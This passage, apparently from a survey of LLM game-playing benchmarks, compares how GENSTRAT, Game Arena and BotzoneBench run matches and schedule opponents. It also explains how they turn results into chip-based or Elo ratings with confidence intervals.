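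There were six axes because Shadarevian and colleagues chose the games before they had calculated the final five. They used an earlier set, estimated for the whole pool in a cheaper screening run with 1,000 random deals and 64 sampled opponents per game:

| Screening axis | How the program calculated it |
|---|---|
| State space | log₁₀ of the number of distinct information states in random play |
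| Temporal depth | For each type of decision, how often it occurs × the share of payoff variance its actions explain × how many decisions the player still has to make, then summed |
| Information sensitivity | How often the best action in an information state differs from the best action for that type of decision overall |
| Opponent modelling | How often the best action changes from one sampled opponent to another |
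| Risk | The average payoff a player gives up by choosing the action with the best bad outcome (the 10th percentile) |
| Brittleness | log₁₀ of how much the payoff changes after a small random change to the player's policy |

Some of the names resemble those of the final axes, but the quantities differ. The earlier state-space count left out decisions in which a player chooses an amount, such as the size of a bet, and it treated situations as the same even if the player had seen different cards. The two temporal axes differ even more. Temporal depth multiplies how much an action matters on average by the number of decisions still to come, so a bet on an unseen coin scores zero instead of the maximum. But it doesn't account for whether the action's value depends on later events. A game with one obviously terrible opening move and many later decisions could therefore score high, although a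 player needs little planning to avoid that move.

Because of this change, the 50 games are spread out on the old axes but not necessarily on the new ones. Some combinations of the final five may be rare or missing, which would make it harder to tell their effects apart. The low variance inflation factors suggest that this problem is limited. The old and new axes also give broadly similar rankings of the games by difficulty. When Shadarevian and colleagues combined each set of axes into a single complexity score, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79, and seven of the eight hardest games were the same.

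## Running the matches

Two tournaments can use the same games and still rank models differently, because the results also depend on how the organisers run the matches. The organisers have to decide what to show each model, what to do with unusable replies, whether models have access to earlier deals, and which players face each other.

### What the model sees

*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) prints a complete prompt for one decision in Kuhn poker. The prompt gives the model's card (the Jack), the betting so far (one check) and the pot (two chips, one of them the model's). It then lists the legal actions by number, with 0 for checking and 1 for betting. The model must explain its reasoning, choose an action and reply in JSON. This is Bob's decision after Alice passes, where the equilibrium policy is to bluff one time in three.

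The prompt names the game but doesn't explain the rules, so the model has to know Kuhn poker already. It also contains two conflicting instructions, one to reply only with 0 or 1 and another to reply only in JSON. A model that follows the first instruction may choose a good action but give it in the wrong format.

BotzoneBench, like GENSTRAT, gives the model the full rules, although its games are well known. The system prompt contains these rules, the notation and the answer format. At each turn, a message gives the model its seat, the current position, the legal moves and, in games with hidden information, the public actions so far. Li and colleagues don't tell the model how to reason about strategy, since they want to test the model and not the prompt.

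A menu of legal actions makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to work out which moves the rules allow. GENSTRAT's engine even leaves out actions that the player doesn't have the resources for. But the menu can still contain useless options. According to the rulebook of seed 4643, an action whose preconditions aren't met, such as one that needs cards when the hand is empty, has no effect.

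The software that connects a model to a game, called a harness, writes the prompts and reads the replies. It can affect the results substantially. When Game Arena re-evaluated eight models under an updated harness in September 2026, all eight gained between 21 and 101 Elo points. A gain of 101 points would raise a model's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%. New opponents joined over the same period, which also shifts ratings, but none of the 15 models with unchanged entries gained more than 19 points.

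### When a reply is unusable

In GENSTRAT, the engine plays a random legal action when it can't read a model's reply. This never happened for seven of the twelve models. It happened most often for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 79 of 23,734 moves (0.33%), followed by GPT-5.4, on 13 of 11,021 (0.12%). Llama 3.3 70B finished last, but the engine never replaced any of its 25,945 moves, so unreadable replies can't explain its poor result.

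The fallbacks affected 0.8% of Flash-Lite's matches. Even if they had lowered its chip margin by five chips in each of those matches, its average margin would have fallen by only 0.04 chips per match.

Organisers could instead ask the model to try again or declare the match lost. A forfeit rule is far harsher in long games because a model has more chances to make an error. Players in GENSTRAT make an average of 2.4 moves per match, compared with about 42 in a Game Arena chess game and 258 in a poker episode. At Flash-Lite's error rate, a model would forfeit 0.8% of its GENSTRAT matches, 13% of its chess games and 57% of its poker episodes.

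How much a random move hurts a model's play also depends on the game. With two actions available, the engine picks the model's intended one half the time. In chess, most random moves are bad and some lose a piece at once. Retries avoid both problems, but they hide the model's tendency to make illegal moves, which matters to anyone who wants to use it. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues log illegal moves, so they can report them separately from the results.

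Timeouts are harder to judge, because the server may have failed or the model may still have been generating its answer. BotzoneBench allows 300 seconds per decision and replays games that end because of technical failures such as a lost connection. Shadarevian and colleagues removed matches with timeouts from their data. If a model runs out of time mainly in difficult positions, removing or replaying those matches makes it look better than it is. There is some reason to expect this pattern, since Go's complexity so often led to timeouts, invalid moves and breakdowns in reasoning late in the game that Li and colleagues left it out of their benchmark.

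### Playing without memory

In GENSTRAT's seed 4968, GPT-6 Astra, the top-rated model, lost a lot of chips because it played without memory of earlier deals. The game has three cards, and everyone learns who holds the Queen, so the other player must have the Jack or the King. In equilibrium, that player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack with probability 9/13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out in its written reasoning and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called with the Queen every time, so each bluff lost six chips.

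A player with a memory would soon have stopped bluffing, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could have adapted.

The lack of memory also protects predictable players. Suppose Alice never opens with a bet in Kuhn poker and always calls with the Queen. If Bob plays an equilibrium strategy, she loses 1/18 of a chip per deal, the same as a perfect player. If Bob noticed her habit and stopped bluffing, her loss would triple to 1/6 of a chip. But Bob can't notice it in a single deal, so this kind of weakness rarely lowers a player's score in a tournament like GENSTRAT.

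Longer matches would test both abilities, but they would produce less evidence per dollar. A hundred deals in GENSTRAT provide 50 separate comparisons between two models. A Game Arena poker episode also has 100 hands, but it counts as a single win, loss or draw in the ratings.

### Swapping seats

The cards usually affect the result of a single deal more than skill does. In GENSTRAT, the models therefore play each deal twice with the same random seed, swapping seats in between. Suppose the cards favour Alice's seat, and whichever model sits there wins 4 chips:

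| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| X plays Alice | +4 | −4 |
| Y plays Alice | −4 | +4 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose X plays the bad seat better, folding early in the second deal and losing 1 chip instead of 4. X then gains 3 chips over the two deals, although both models played the same cards. Its chip margins are +8 and −2, an average of +3 per deal.

The cancellation is often exact. Of 600 combinations of a model and a game, Shadarevian and colleagues found 68 with an average margin of exactly zero. In 59 of these, the two halves of every paired deal cancelled out. In seed 12140, for example, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each met only GPT-5.4 and broke even with it. Without paired deals, so many exact ties would be very unlikely.

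Luck doesn't cancel completely when the models make different choices. If X bets and Y checks in the same position, the two deals may enter different phases, and the same seed then produces different events. Game Arena also repeats episodes with the same seed and swapped seats. Accounting for this pairing narrows its confidence intervals by about 12% in Bargaining and 10% in poker, roughly the same effect as playing 28% and 23% more episodes.

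Seats matter even in games without cards. In the board game Dark Hex, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. If two equally good models played 40 games and one always moved first, that model would win about 25 and look about 82 Elo points stronger. If each moved first in 20 games, each would be expected to win 20.

If one episode of a pair is missing, the bias can return, so Shadarevian and colleagues kept only complete pairs. Game Arena leaves the missing episode in its queue, even if it needs no more games between those two models.

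### Choosing opponents

In a full round-robin, every model plays every other model. This is simple and fair, but the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Twelve models form 66 pairings, and 39 form 741. If all twelve GENSTRAT models had played 20 paired deals against each other in all 50 games, the tournament would have needed 132,000 matches instead of 40,412.

The nine models in GENSTRAT's spring tournament all met one another, though each pair played only some of the games. Three newer models joined in September and played only a few opponents:

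| September model | Opponents | Paired deals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, Llama 3.3 70B | 690 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B | 680 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, by comparison, played 5,245 paired deals against all eleven other models. The confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's rating is three times as wide as Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

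A partial round-robin also relies on indirect comparisons, which aren't always accurate. If A beats B by one chip and B beats C by one chip, A should beat C by about two. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 0.02 chips per deal, and GPT-5.4 lost to Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.44. From these results alone, one would expect GPT-6 Astra to lose to Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.42, but it won by 0.84 when they played each other.

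Luck may account for much of the difference, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 played only 80 paired deals. The same pairs also didn't always play the same games. But the difference still shows the risk of ranking models that have never played each other, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### A fixed ladder of programs

In BotzoneBench, Li and colleagues mostly test models against conventional game programs rather than against each other. The programs come from Botzone, a platform where people have uploaded over 213,000 of them, and are grouped into levels of increasing strength. The lowest level plays random legal moves. Each level above it typically beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games, a gap of roughly 150 to 380 Elo points. Where enough programs exist, a level contains two or four of them, so that a model can't do well just by exploiting the quirks of one.

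A model plays each program 32 times in games without hidden information and 64 times in the others, with the seats swapped and the same set of random seeds for every matchup. The work grows in proportion to the number of models. With a ladder of six programs, organisers who add a fortieth model run six new pairings in each game, compared with 39 in a full round-robin.

The programs don't change, so scores against them remain comparable from year to year. These scores are also easier to interpret than a ranking of models against each other, which shows only which models play better than others. For example, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested played several games about as well as middle- to upper-level programs.

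However, the ladder separates models less finely. If a model wins half of 32 games, the standard error of its win rate is about nine percentage points, so two models on the same level may be hard to tell apart. The ladder also can't distinguish between models that beat the top program. It needs programs of graded strength too, and these don't exist for a newly generated game. gg-bench trains an artificial player for each game, but this doesn't guarantee a strong opponent.

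### Game Arena's scheduler

Plomecka and colleagues keep direct matches between models but play fewer of them when the order of two models is already clear. In most games, they plan 20 episodes for each seating of a pair, or 40 in total. Four in a Row and Bargaining have targets of 40 per seating, and poker has 100. About every four minutes, a program goes through these steps for each game:

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished episodes. This gives every model i an estimated strength θᵢ, as well as estimates of how uncertain the strengths are.
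2. For each pair, it calculates the gap in strength, d = θᵢ − θⱼ, and the variance of that gap, V = Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ. Cᵢᵢ is the variance of model i's strength, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the two strengths.
3. It turns these into a confidence that the stronger-looking model really is stronger, q = Φ(|d| / √V), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. It reduces the target T to (1 − x³)T, rounded down, where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
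5. It requests the episodes still missing from the new target.

Suppose the gap between two models is 2.05 times its standard error. The confidence is then 0.98, so x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216. The scheduler keeps 78.4% of the target, or 78 of 100 planned episodes. If it has already created 60 episodes, it requests 18 more. The cube makes the reduction slow at first and steep near certainty:

| Gap divided by its standard error | Confidence | Episodes kept out of 100 |
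|---|---|---|
| 1.64 or less | 0.95 or less | 100 |
| 1.88 | 0.97 | 93 |
| 2.05 | 0.98 | 78 |
| 2.33 | 0.99 | 48 |
| 3.09 | 0.999 | 5 |

Results against other opponents also affect the scheduler's confidence about which of two models is stronger. If model i nearly always beats a third model and model j nearly always loses to it, i is probably stronger than j, so the confidence can be high after only a few games between them. A pair that has never met starts with a confidence of 0.5 and the full target.

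Because the scheduler checks the results so often, it could stop the matches while a weaker model is ahead after a lucky start. The slow initial reduction gives some protection, and the target rises again if later results lower the confidence. In simulations where Plomecka and colleagues knew the true strengths, the scheduler correctly ordered 99.87% of the pairs whose confidence was above 0.95.

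### What the scheduler saved

Game Arena played 147,015 episodes, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 it would have needed to give every scheduled pair its full target. The cost fell from $3.81 million to $1.44 million.

| Game | Target per pair | Average played | Episodes saved | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 | 12.4 | 68.9% | $8.26 |
| Checkers | 40 | 13.3 | 66.7% | $6.08 |
| Four in a Row | 80 | 21.8 | 72.7% | $3.62 |
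| Dots and Boxes | 40 | 16.9 | 57.7% | $7.10 |
| Lines of Action | 40 | 14.0 | 65.1% | $6.63 |
| Poker | 200 | 79.2 | 60.4% | $34.82 |
| Dark Hex | 40 | 17.3 | 56.7% | $0.78 |
| Bargaining | 80 | 39.6 | 50.5% | $0.56 |
| Word Association | 40 | 15.4 | 61.5% | $0.73 |
| Coin Game | 40 | 16.0 | 60.0% | $2.29 |

The scheduler saves the most episodes when models differ widely in strength. The best and worst models are 1,648 Elo points apart in chess and 317 apart in Bargaining, where many more pairs are too close to settle early. Across the suite, pairs within 40 Elo points used 95.6% of their planned episodes, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

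These percentages depend on the original targets, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for practical reasons, without calculating how many episodes they needed. With smaller targets, the same method would have saved less. The cost of adding models is easier to interpret. Matches for the 16 models added after the first release cost about $639,000, or about $40,000 per model.

The savings in Word Association and the Coin Game are also too high because of a counting error. In these games, where each team is two copies of one model, the scheduler counted each copy's result against each opposing copy separately, so one episode counted as four.

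Four times the evidence roughly halves the standard error. A gap of 1.2 standard errors would look like 2.4, and the confidence would rise from 0.88 to 0.99. The scheduler would then keep only 8 of 20 planned episodes when it should keep all 20. In simulations of the two games, counting each episode once lowered the savings from 79.6% to 69.2% in Word Association and from 75.6% to 62.8% in the Coin Game.

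The other eight games saved 61.9% of their episodes, so the error barely affects the main conclusion. Even if every scheduled pair in the team games had played its full target, the whole suite would have saved 53.3% of episodes and 61.0% of the cost. The team games are cheap, so they have little effect on the total cost.

### Replaying a complete tournament

To check whether the ranking stayed accurate despite the savings, Plomecka and colleagues ran the scheduler on the recorded results of an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played a full round-robin of 6,120 games. Whenever the scheduler chose another round between two models, they gave it the result of one of that pair's recorded rounds. They repeated this 200 times with the rounds in different random orders.

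The scheduler used an average of 1,462 games, or 23.9% of the total. The researchers compared its ranking with one based on the same number of games spread evenly over all pairs:

| Agreement with the complete tournament | Scheduler | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Pairs within 40 Elo points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same five models at the top | 100% of replays | 54.5% of replays |
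| Typical error in the ratings | 36.2 Elo points | 34.1 Elo points |

The scheduler ranked the models more accurately than the even spread did, but its estimates of their exact ratings were slightly worse. It also put the complete tournament's second-placed model first in 77.5% of replays, compared with 47.0% for the even spread. This may not be a mistake, since the top two models were only 6.7 Elo points apart, far less than the margin of error.

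The comparison somewhat favours the scheduler. It plays close pairs up to their full target, so for those pairs it has exactly the same games as the complete tournament, including any lucky results. Simulations with known strengths avoid this problem and show a smaller advantage. With 30 models, the scheduler put 97.4% of pairs in the right order, compared with 96.7% for the same number of games spread evenly and 98.1% for a full round-robin.

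The scheduler can also shift a model's overall rating across the ten games. In another simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed one model at a time and let the scheduler add it back. The top three models ended up 61 to 71 Elo points below their usual ratings. A model may be far ahead of an opponent in one game and level with it in another, but the overall rating combines both results into a single number. The simulated scheduler usually stopped the most one-sided matchups after two episodes, while the live system had played an average of 6.9. Close matchups therefore made up more of the record and pulled the best models' ratings towards the middle.

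## Turning match results into ratings

A tournament produces a list of results between pairs of models, many of which played different opponents in different games. GENSTRAT and Game Arena each reduce this list to one strength rating per model, but GENSTRAT counts chips while Game Arena counts wins.

### Strength in chips

Shadarevian and colleagues assume that every model has a fixed strength α, and that the chip margin in a match between models i and j is

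margin = αᵢ − αⱼ + luck

They choose the strengths that fit the recorded margins with the smallest sum of squared errors. Only differences between strengths matter, so they also require the strengths to add up to zero, which makes zero the average strength of the models in the tournament.

Suppose three models play each other equally often. A beats B by 2 chips on average, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 3. In a balanced tournament like this, a model's strength is the sum of its average margins divided by the number of models:

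| Model | Average margins | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 and +3 | 5/3 = +1.67 |
| B | −2 and +1 | −1/3 = −0.33 |
| C | −1 and −3 | −4/3 = −1.33 |

The strengths reproduce all three results exactly because the margins add up (2 + 1 = 3). A margin is the difference between the two players' gains, so a gap of 2 between A and B means A gains one chip per deal and B loses one.

If the tournament isn't balanced, average margins are misleading, and the regression corrects them. Suppose a fourth model, D, plays only C and beats it by 1. D's average margin is +1 and B's is −0.5, but the regression gives them the same strength because they did equally well against C.

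A correction like this has a large effect in seed 4968, the game in which GPT-6 Astra kept bluffing against a model that always called. GPT-6 Astra's average margin there was +0.90, but its opponent was Llama 3.3 70B, whose strength in that game is −1.85. GPT-6 Astra's strength is therefore −1.85 + 0.90 = −0.95, the second lowest of the twelve.

### Strength in wins

Game Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a positive strength γ and predicts that i beats j with probability

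γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If A wins three of four episodes against B, the best estimate is that A is three times as strong as B. Plomecka and colleagues count a draw as half a win and convert each strength γ to the Elo scale with the formula 400 log₁₀ γ, so a threefold advantage is a gap of 191 Elo points.

With many models there is no simple formula for the strengths, so a program finds them by repetition:

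1. Give every model a strength of 1.
2. Replace each model's strength with Wᵢ / Σⱼ [Nᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)], where Wᵢ is the number of episodes i has won and Nᵢⱼ is the number it has played against j.
3. Rescale the strengths so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths barely change.

In the two-model example, the first pass gives A a value of 3 / (4/2) = 1.5 and B a value of 1 / (4/2) = 0.5, which are already in the correct ratio of 3 to 1.

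Poker and Bargaining are two of Game Arena's ten games but account for 40% of its episodes, so a plain count of wins would give them twice the weight they would have if all games counted equally. Plomecka and colleagues therefore weight each episode by 1/N, where N is the number of episodes recorded for that game, which gives every game a total weight of one. Chess has 8,838 episodes and Bargaining has 28,326, so one chess episode counts as much as 3.2 Bargaining episodes.

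Even when all games have equal weight, the ranking depends more on games in which the better model usually wins. In a game where most results are close to even, every model gets about half the available wins, so the game does little to separate them.

The overall rating comes from the combined win rate across games, not from an average of the ratings in each game. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time at chess, a gap of 382 points, and half the time at another game, a gap of zero. The average gap is 191 points, but the combined win rate is 70%, which corresponds to a gap of 147. If A improved to 99% at chess, the chess gap would grow to 798 points, but the overall gap would only reach 186. This helps explain why the overall ratings span 346 points while the chess ratings span 1,648.

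### When margins and wins disagree

A model can win most of its matches and still lose chips overall. If it wins 1 chip in each of nine matches and loses 10 chips in the tenth, its win rate is 90%, but its average margin is −0.1 chips per match.

In betting games, this pattern can come from a deliberate style of play. A player who often bluffs for small pots wins many deals but loses a lot when someone calls with a strong hand. A careful player who folds most weak hands loses many deals by small amounts and wins a few large pots.

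Shadarevian and colleagues chose margins because they told the models to maximize their expected chips. When they instead fitted a Bradley–Terry model to wins, leaving out ties, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. With twelve models, this means that a model typically moved a little over two places. The ranking by wins favoured models that won often but by small amounts. It would unfairly penalize a model for giving up small pots when its instructions were to collect chips.

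Wins can be a poor measure of success in Bargaining too, because both players can gain. If Game Arena awards the win to whoever gets the higher payoff, a model that accepts a deal giving it 5 points and its opponent 8 loses the match. Refusing the deal would leave both with nothing and count as a draw. A model could then improve its rating by turning down agreements that would have benefited it.

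### Adding chips across games

Margins aren't directly comparable between games with different bet sizes. Suppose X beats Y by 0.2 chips in each of four games with small bets and loses by 1 chip in a game with bets ten times as large. X is behind by 0.2 chips in total, even though it won four of the five games. Dividing the margin in the large game by ten puts X ahead by 0.7.

Shadarevian and colleagues tested how much the choice of unit matters by dividing each game's margins by the standard deviation of its payoff in random play. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original, and the groups of strong, middling and weak models stayed the same. The choice of unit matters much less here than the choice between margins and wins.

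### How certain the ratings are

Both teams estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates running the tournament again. For GENSTRAT, a program draws paired deals at random from the 20,206 on record, putting each pair back after drawing it, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. The program fits the models' strengths to this sample and repeats the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's fitted strengths form its confidence interval.

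The program draws both deals of a pair together because they share the same cards. Suppose two equally good models play 20 paired deals, and whoever has the better seat always wins by 8 chips. The two results in each pair cancel out, so the average is exactly zero in every repeat of the match. A program that drew the 40 deals separately would sometimes draw more wins than losses, and would report a standard error of about 1.3 chips even though luck did not affect the result.

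Plomecka and colleagues draw 500 samples, choosing episodes individually within each game, pairing and seat order. Drawing mirrored episodes together mainly helps in poker and Bargaining, so it made little difference overall, and the average interval was 13.8 Elo points wide either way. Counting each team episode four times, as the scheduler did, would have narrowed the average interval to 12.7 points and made the ratings look more certain than they are.

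These intervals account for luck within a fixed set of games, but not for uncertainty from the choice of games. A rough calculation suggests that this omission matters for GENSTRAT. Excluding Llama, a model's true strength varies from game to game with a standard deviation of about 0.36 chips. That variation alone would give an average over 50 randomly drawn games a standard error of 0.05, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's published interval implies a total standard error of 0.04. Including both sources of uncertainty would make its interval about 1.7 times as wide. The true figure may differ because the researchers selected the games for variety instead of drawing them at random.

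### The two leaderboards

GENSTRAT's strengths are in chips per game:

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
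| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The top four are within 0.09 chips of each other, so the table doesn't show which model is best. It separates the first six from the next three, and those from the last three. Llama is so far behind that it raises everyone else's number. Without Llama, Gemma 4 31B drops from just above average to −0.17, although its play is the same.

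Game Arena's ratings are in Elo points:

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 | 21 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 176–190 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 | 22 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 178 | 172–185 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 | 23 | Gemini 3 Flash | 178 | 171–184 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 | 24 | GPT-5.2 | 177 | 170–183 |
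| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 | 25 | o3 | 165 | 158–171 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 | 26 | Grok 4.5 | 148 | 142–153 |
| 7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266 | 259–273 | 27 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 140–154 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 242–254 | 28 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 134 | 127–141 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 232 | 225–238 | 29 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 122 | 116–129 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 228 | 222–234 | 30 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 | 111–127 |
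| 11 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 226 | 219–235 | 31 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 114 | 108–121 |
| 12 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 222 | 215–229 | 32 | Grok 4.20 | 106 | 100–114 |
| 13 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 216–228 | 33 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 104 | 96–111 |
| 14 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 211 | 203–218 | 34 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 93–107 |
| 15 | GPT-5.4 | 208 | 201–214 | 35 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 88–102 |
| 16 | GPT-6 Sol | 202 | 194–208 | 36 | GPT-5 mini | 87 | 79–94 |
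| 17 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201 | 193–210 | 37 | GPT-5.4 mini | 81 | 74–89 |
| 18 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 201 | 195–207 | 38 | Grok 4.3 | 81 | 73–88 |
| 19 | Grok 4.7 | 195 | 189–202 | 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 69–86 |
| 20 | Grok 4.6 | 192 | 186–199 | | | | |

For 693 of the 741 possible pairs of models, the 95% interval for the difference between the two ratings excludes zero, so their order is clear. But this holds for only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs. A narrow interval doesn't guarantee a clear rank. GPT-5.4 has one of the most precise ratings, but it isn't clearly separated from several of its neighbours, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a wider interval and a clear lead. GPT-5.4's rating is precise because it has played many close episodes, which carry the most information. An episode between equals gives about five times as much information about the rating gap as one in which the favourite has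 a 95% chance of winning.

Gemini 4 Carbon has no poker results because it joined after the last update to the poker data. If its lead would be smaller at poker than at the other nine games, its rating is higher than it would be with poker included. Missing games seem to matter little in general, since the 26 models with results in all ten games kept almost the same order when the researchers ranked only those models.

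Elo ratings have no natural zero. In the first release, the researchers set the rating of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to zero, but that model gained 95 points with the updated harness. If they had kept anchoring the scale to the weakest model, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to fall by 105 points between releases. They instead hold constant the average rating of the 15 models with unchanged entries, and on that scale GPT-5.5 fell by 27 points.

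Six models appear on both leaderboards. GPT-6 Astra ranks highest of the six on both, but GPT-5.4 is second in GENSTRAT and fifth in Game Arena. GENSTRAT's intervals for these models overlap so much that the difference in order may be due to chance.

### Changing the games or the formula

A ranking is more believable if it barely changes when something that shouldn't matter is altered. Shadarevian and colleagues removed one game at a time and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.956, and the lowest was 0.879, where four of the 66 pairs switched order. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the most, by three places, when they removed seed 1406, the game in which the models' strengths span nearly eight chips. When they fitted the nine spring models alone, those models stayed in the same order.

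They then ranked the models on 1,000 random selections of games at each of four sizes:

| Games used | Median correlation with the full ranking | Correlation in the worst 5% of selections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.68 or less |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.76 or less |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.78 or less |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.87 or less |

Five games are usually enough to sort the models roughly, but an unlucky choice of five can give a rather different order. The correlations somewhat overstate how well a selection of games predicts the full ranking, because the full ranking includes the selected games, and a selection of 25 makes up half of it. The large gaps between the strong, middling and weak groups also raise the correlations, which can be high even if the order within each group is wrong.

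Game Arena has only ten games, so each one matters more. Removing one reorders between 10 and 26 of the 741 pairs, but the top four models always stay the top four. Plomecka and colleagues also tried six other ways of combining the results:

| Rule | Pairs reordered | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Give each pair of models equal weight | 22 | 4 places |
| Give each category of game equal weight | 30 | 4 places |
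| Rate each game separately, then average the predicted chances of winning | 22 | 3 places |
| Average the raw win rates | 31 | 4 places |
| Average the ranks | 23 | 4 places |
| Count every episode equally | 20 | 5 places |

The same four models lead under every rule except equal weight per category, which moves GPT-5.5 into fourth place ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Dropping the weights changes the order of the fewest pairs of models, so the weighting, though easy to justify, makes little difference in this data. All the rules use the same episodes, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in the choice of games or opponents.

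### Cycles

Methods that give each model a single strength rating assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where these methods give all three moves the same rating and predict even odds for every match.

Partial cycles are harder to spot. Suppose A beats B by 2 chips and B beats C by 1, but A and C are level. The regression gives A +0.67 and B and C −0.33 each. It predicts that A beats both others by 1 and that B and C are level, which is wrong by one chip for every pair. The margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 3, but they would add up to zero if strengths fully explained them.

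Such patterns occur among real programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one built around a value network and the other around a policy network.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
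| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo favours the wrong program in two of the three matches. The last column comes from a method that gives each program two extra numbers, x and y, and adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the rating gap between programs i and j. In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves would have equal ratings, their points (x, y) would be equally spaced around a circle, and the extra term would favour the winning move in every match. However, the method needs more data to estimate the extra numbers, and it no longer predicts results from a simple ranking.

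GENSTRAT's results contain an apparent cycle. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.44 chips, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.45, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.08. Any cycle must include at least one win by a lower-ranked model over a higher-ranked one. The lower-ranked model won in only six of the 47 pairs that met, and none of those wins is statistically significant. Cycles may exist within single games, or be too small to detect in this data, but they don't seem to distort the overall ranking much.

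### Near-copies and changing opponents

Ratings can also change when new models join, even if no model plays better or worse. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, imagine a player A who beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time, because the many close results against B outweigh the one lopsided result against C.

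*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that added eight near-copies to a pool of eight players. Several rating methods then generally ranked the original eight less accurately, especially at the top.

Game Arena's pool contains 14 models from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, eight from Google (including five successive versions of Gemini Flash) and five from xAI. Models from one family may share strengths and weaknesses, in which case a rating partly measures how well a model does against that family. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, adding opponents would change ratings only through luck. But GPT-5.5 lost 27 points and GPT-5.4 mini gained 19 as the pool grew from 23 models to 39, though scheduling more close matches may have contributed. The order was far more stable, with only two of 105 pairs switching places among the 15 unchanged models.

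Similar games cause the same problem as similar models. Five of Game Arena's ten games are classic board games without hidden information, so skill at looking ahead on a board may count up to five times. A rating system cannot detect this by itself. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that Elo-based systems can even reinforce biases in their data.

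### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a rating that ignores copies automatically. In their method, Nash averaging, two imaginary managers each choose a model, or a random mixture of models, to play against the other's. Each manager's payoff is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of winning. A model's rating is its average log-odds against the mixture the managers choose in equilibrium.

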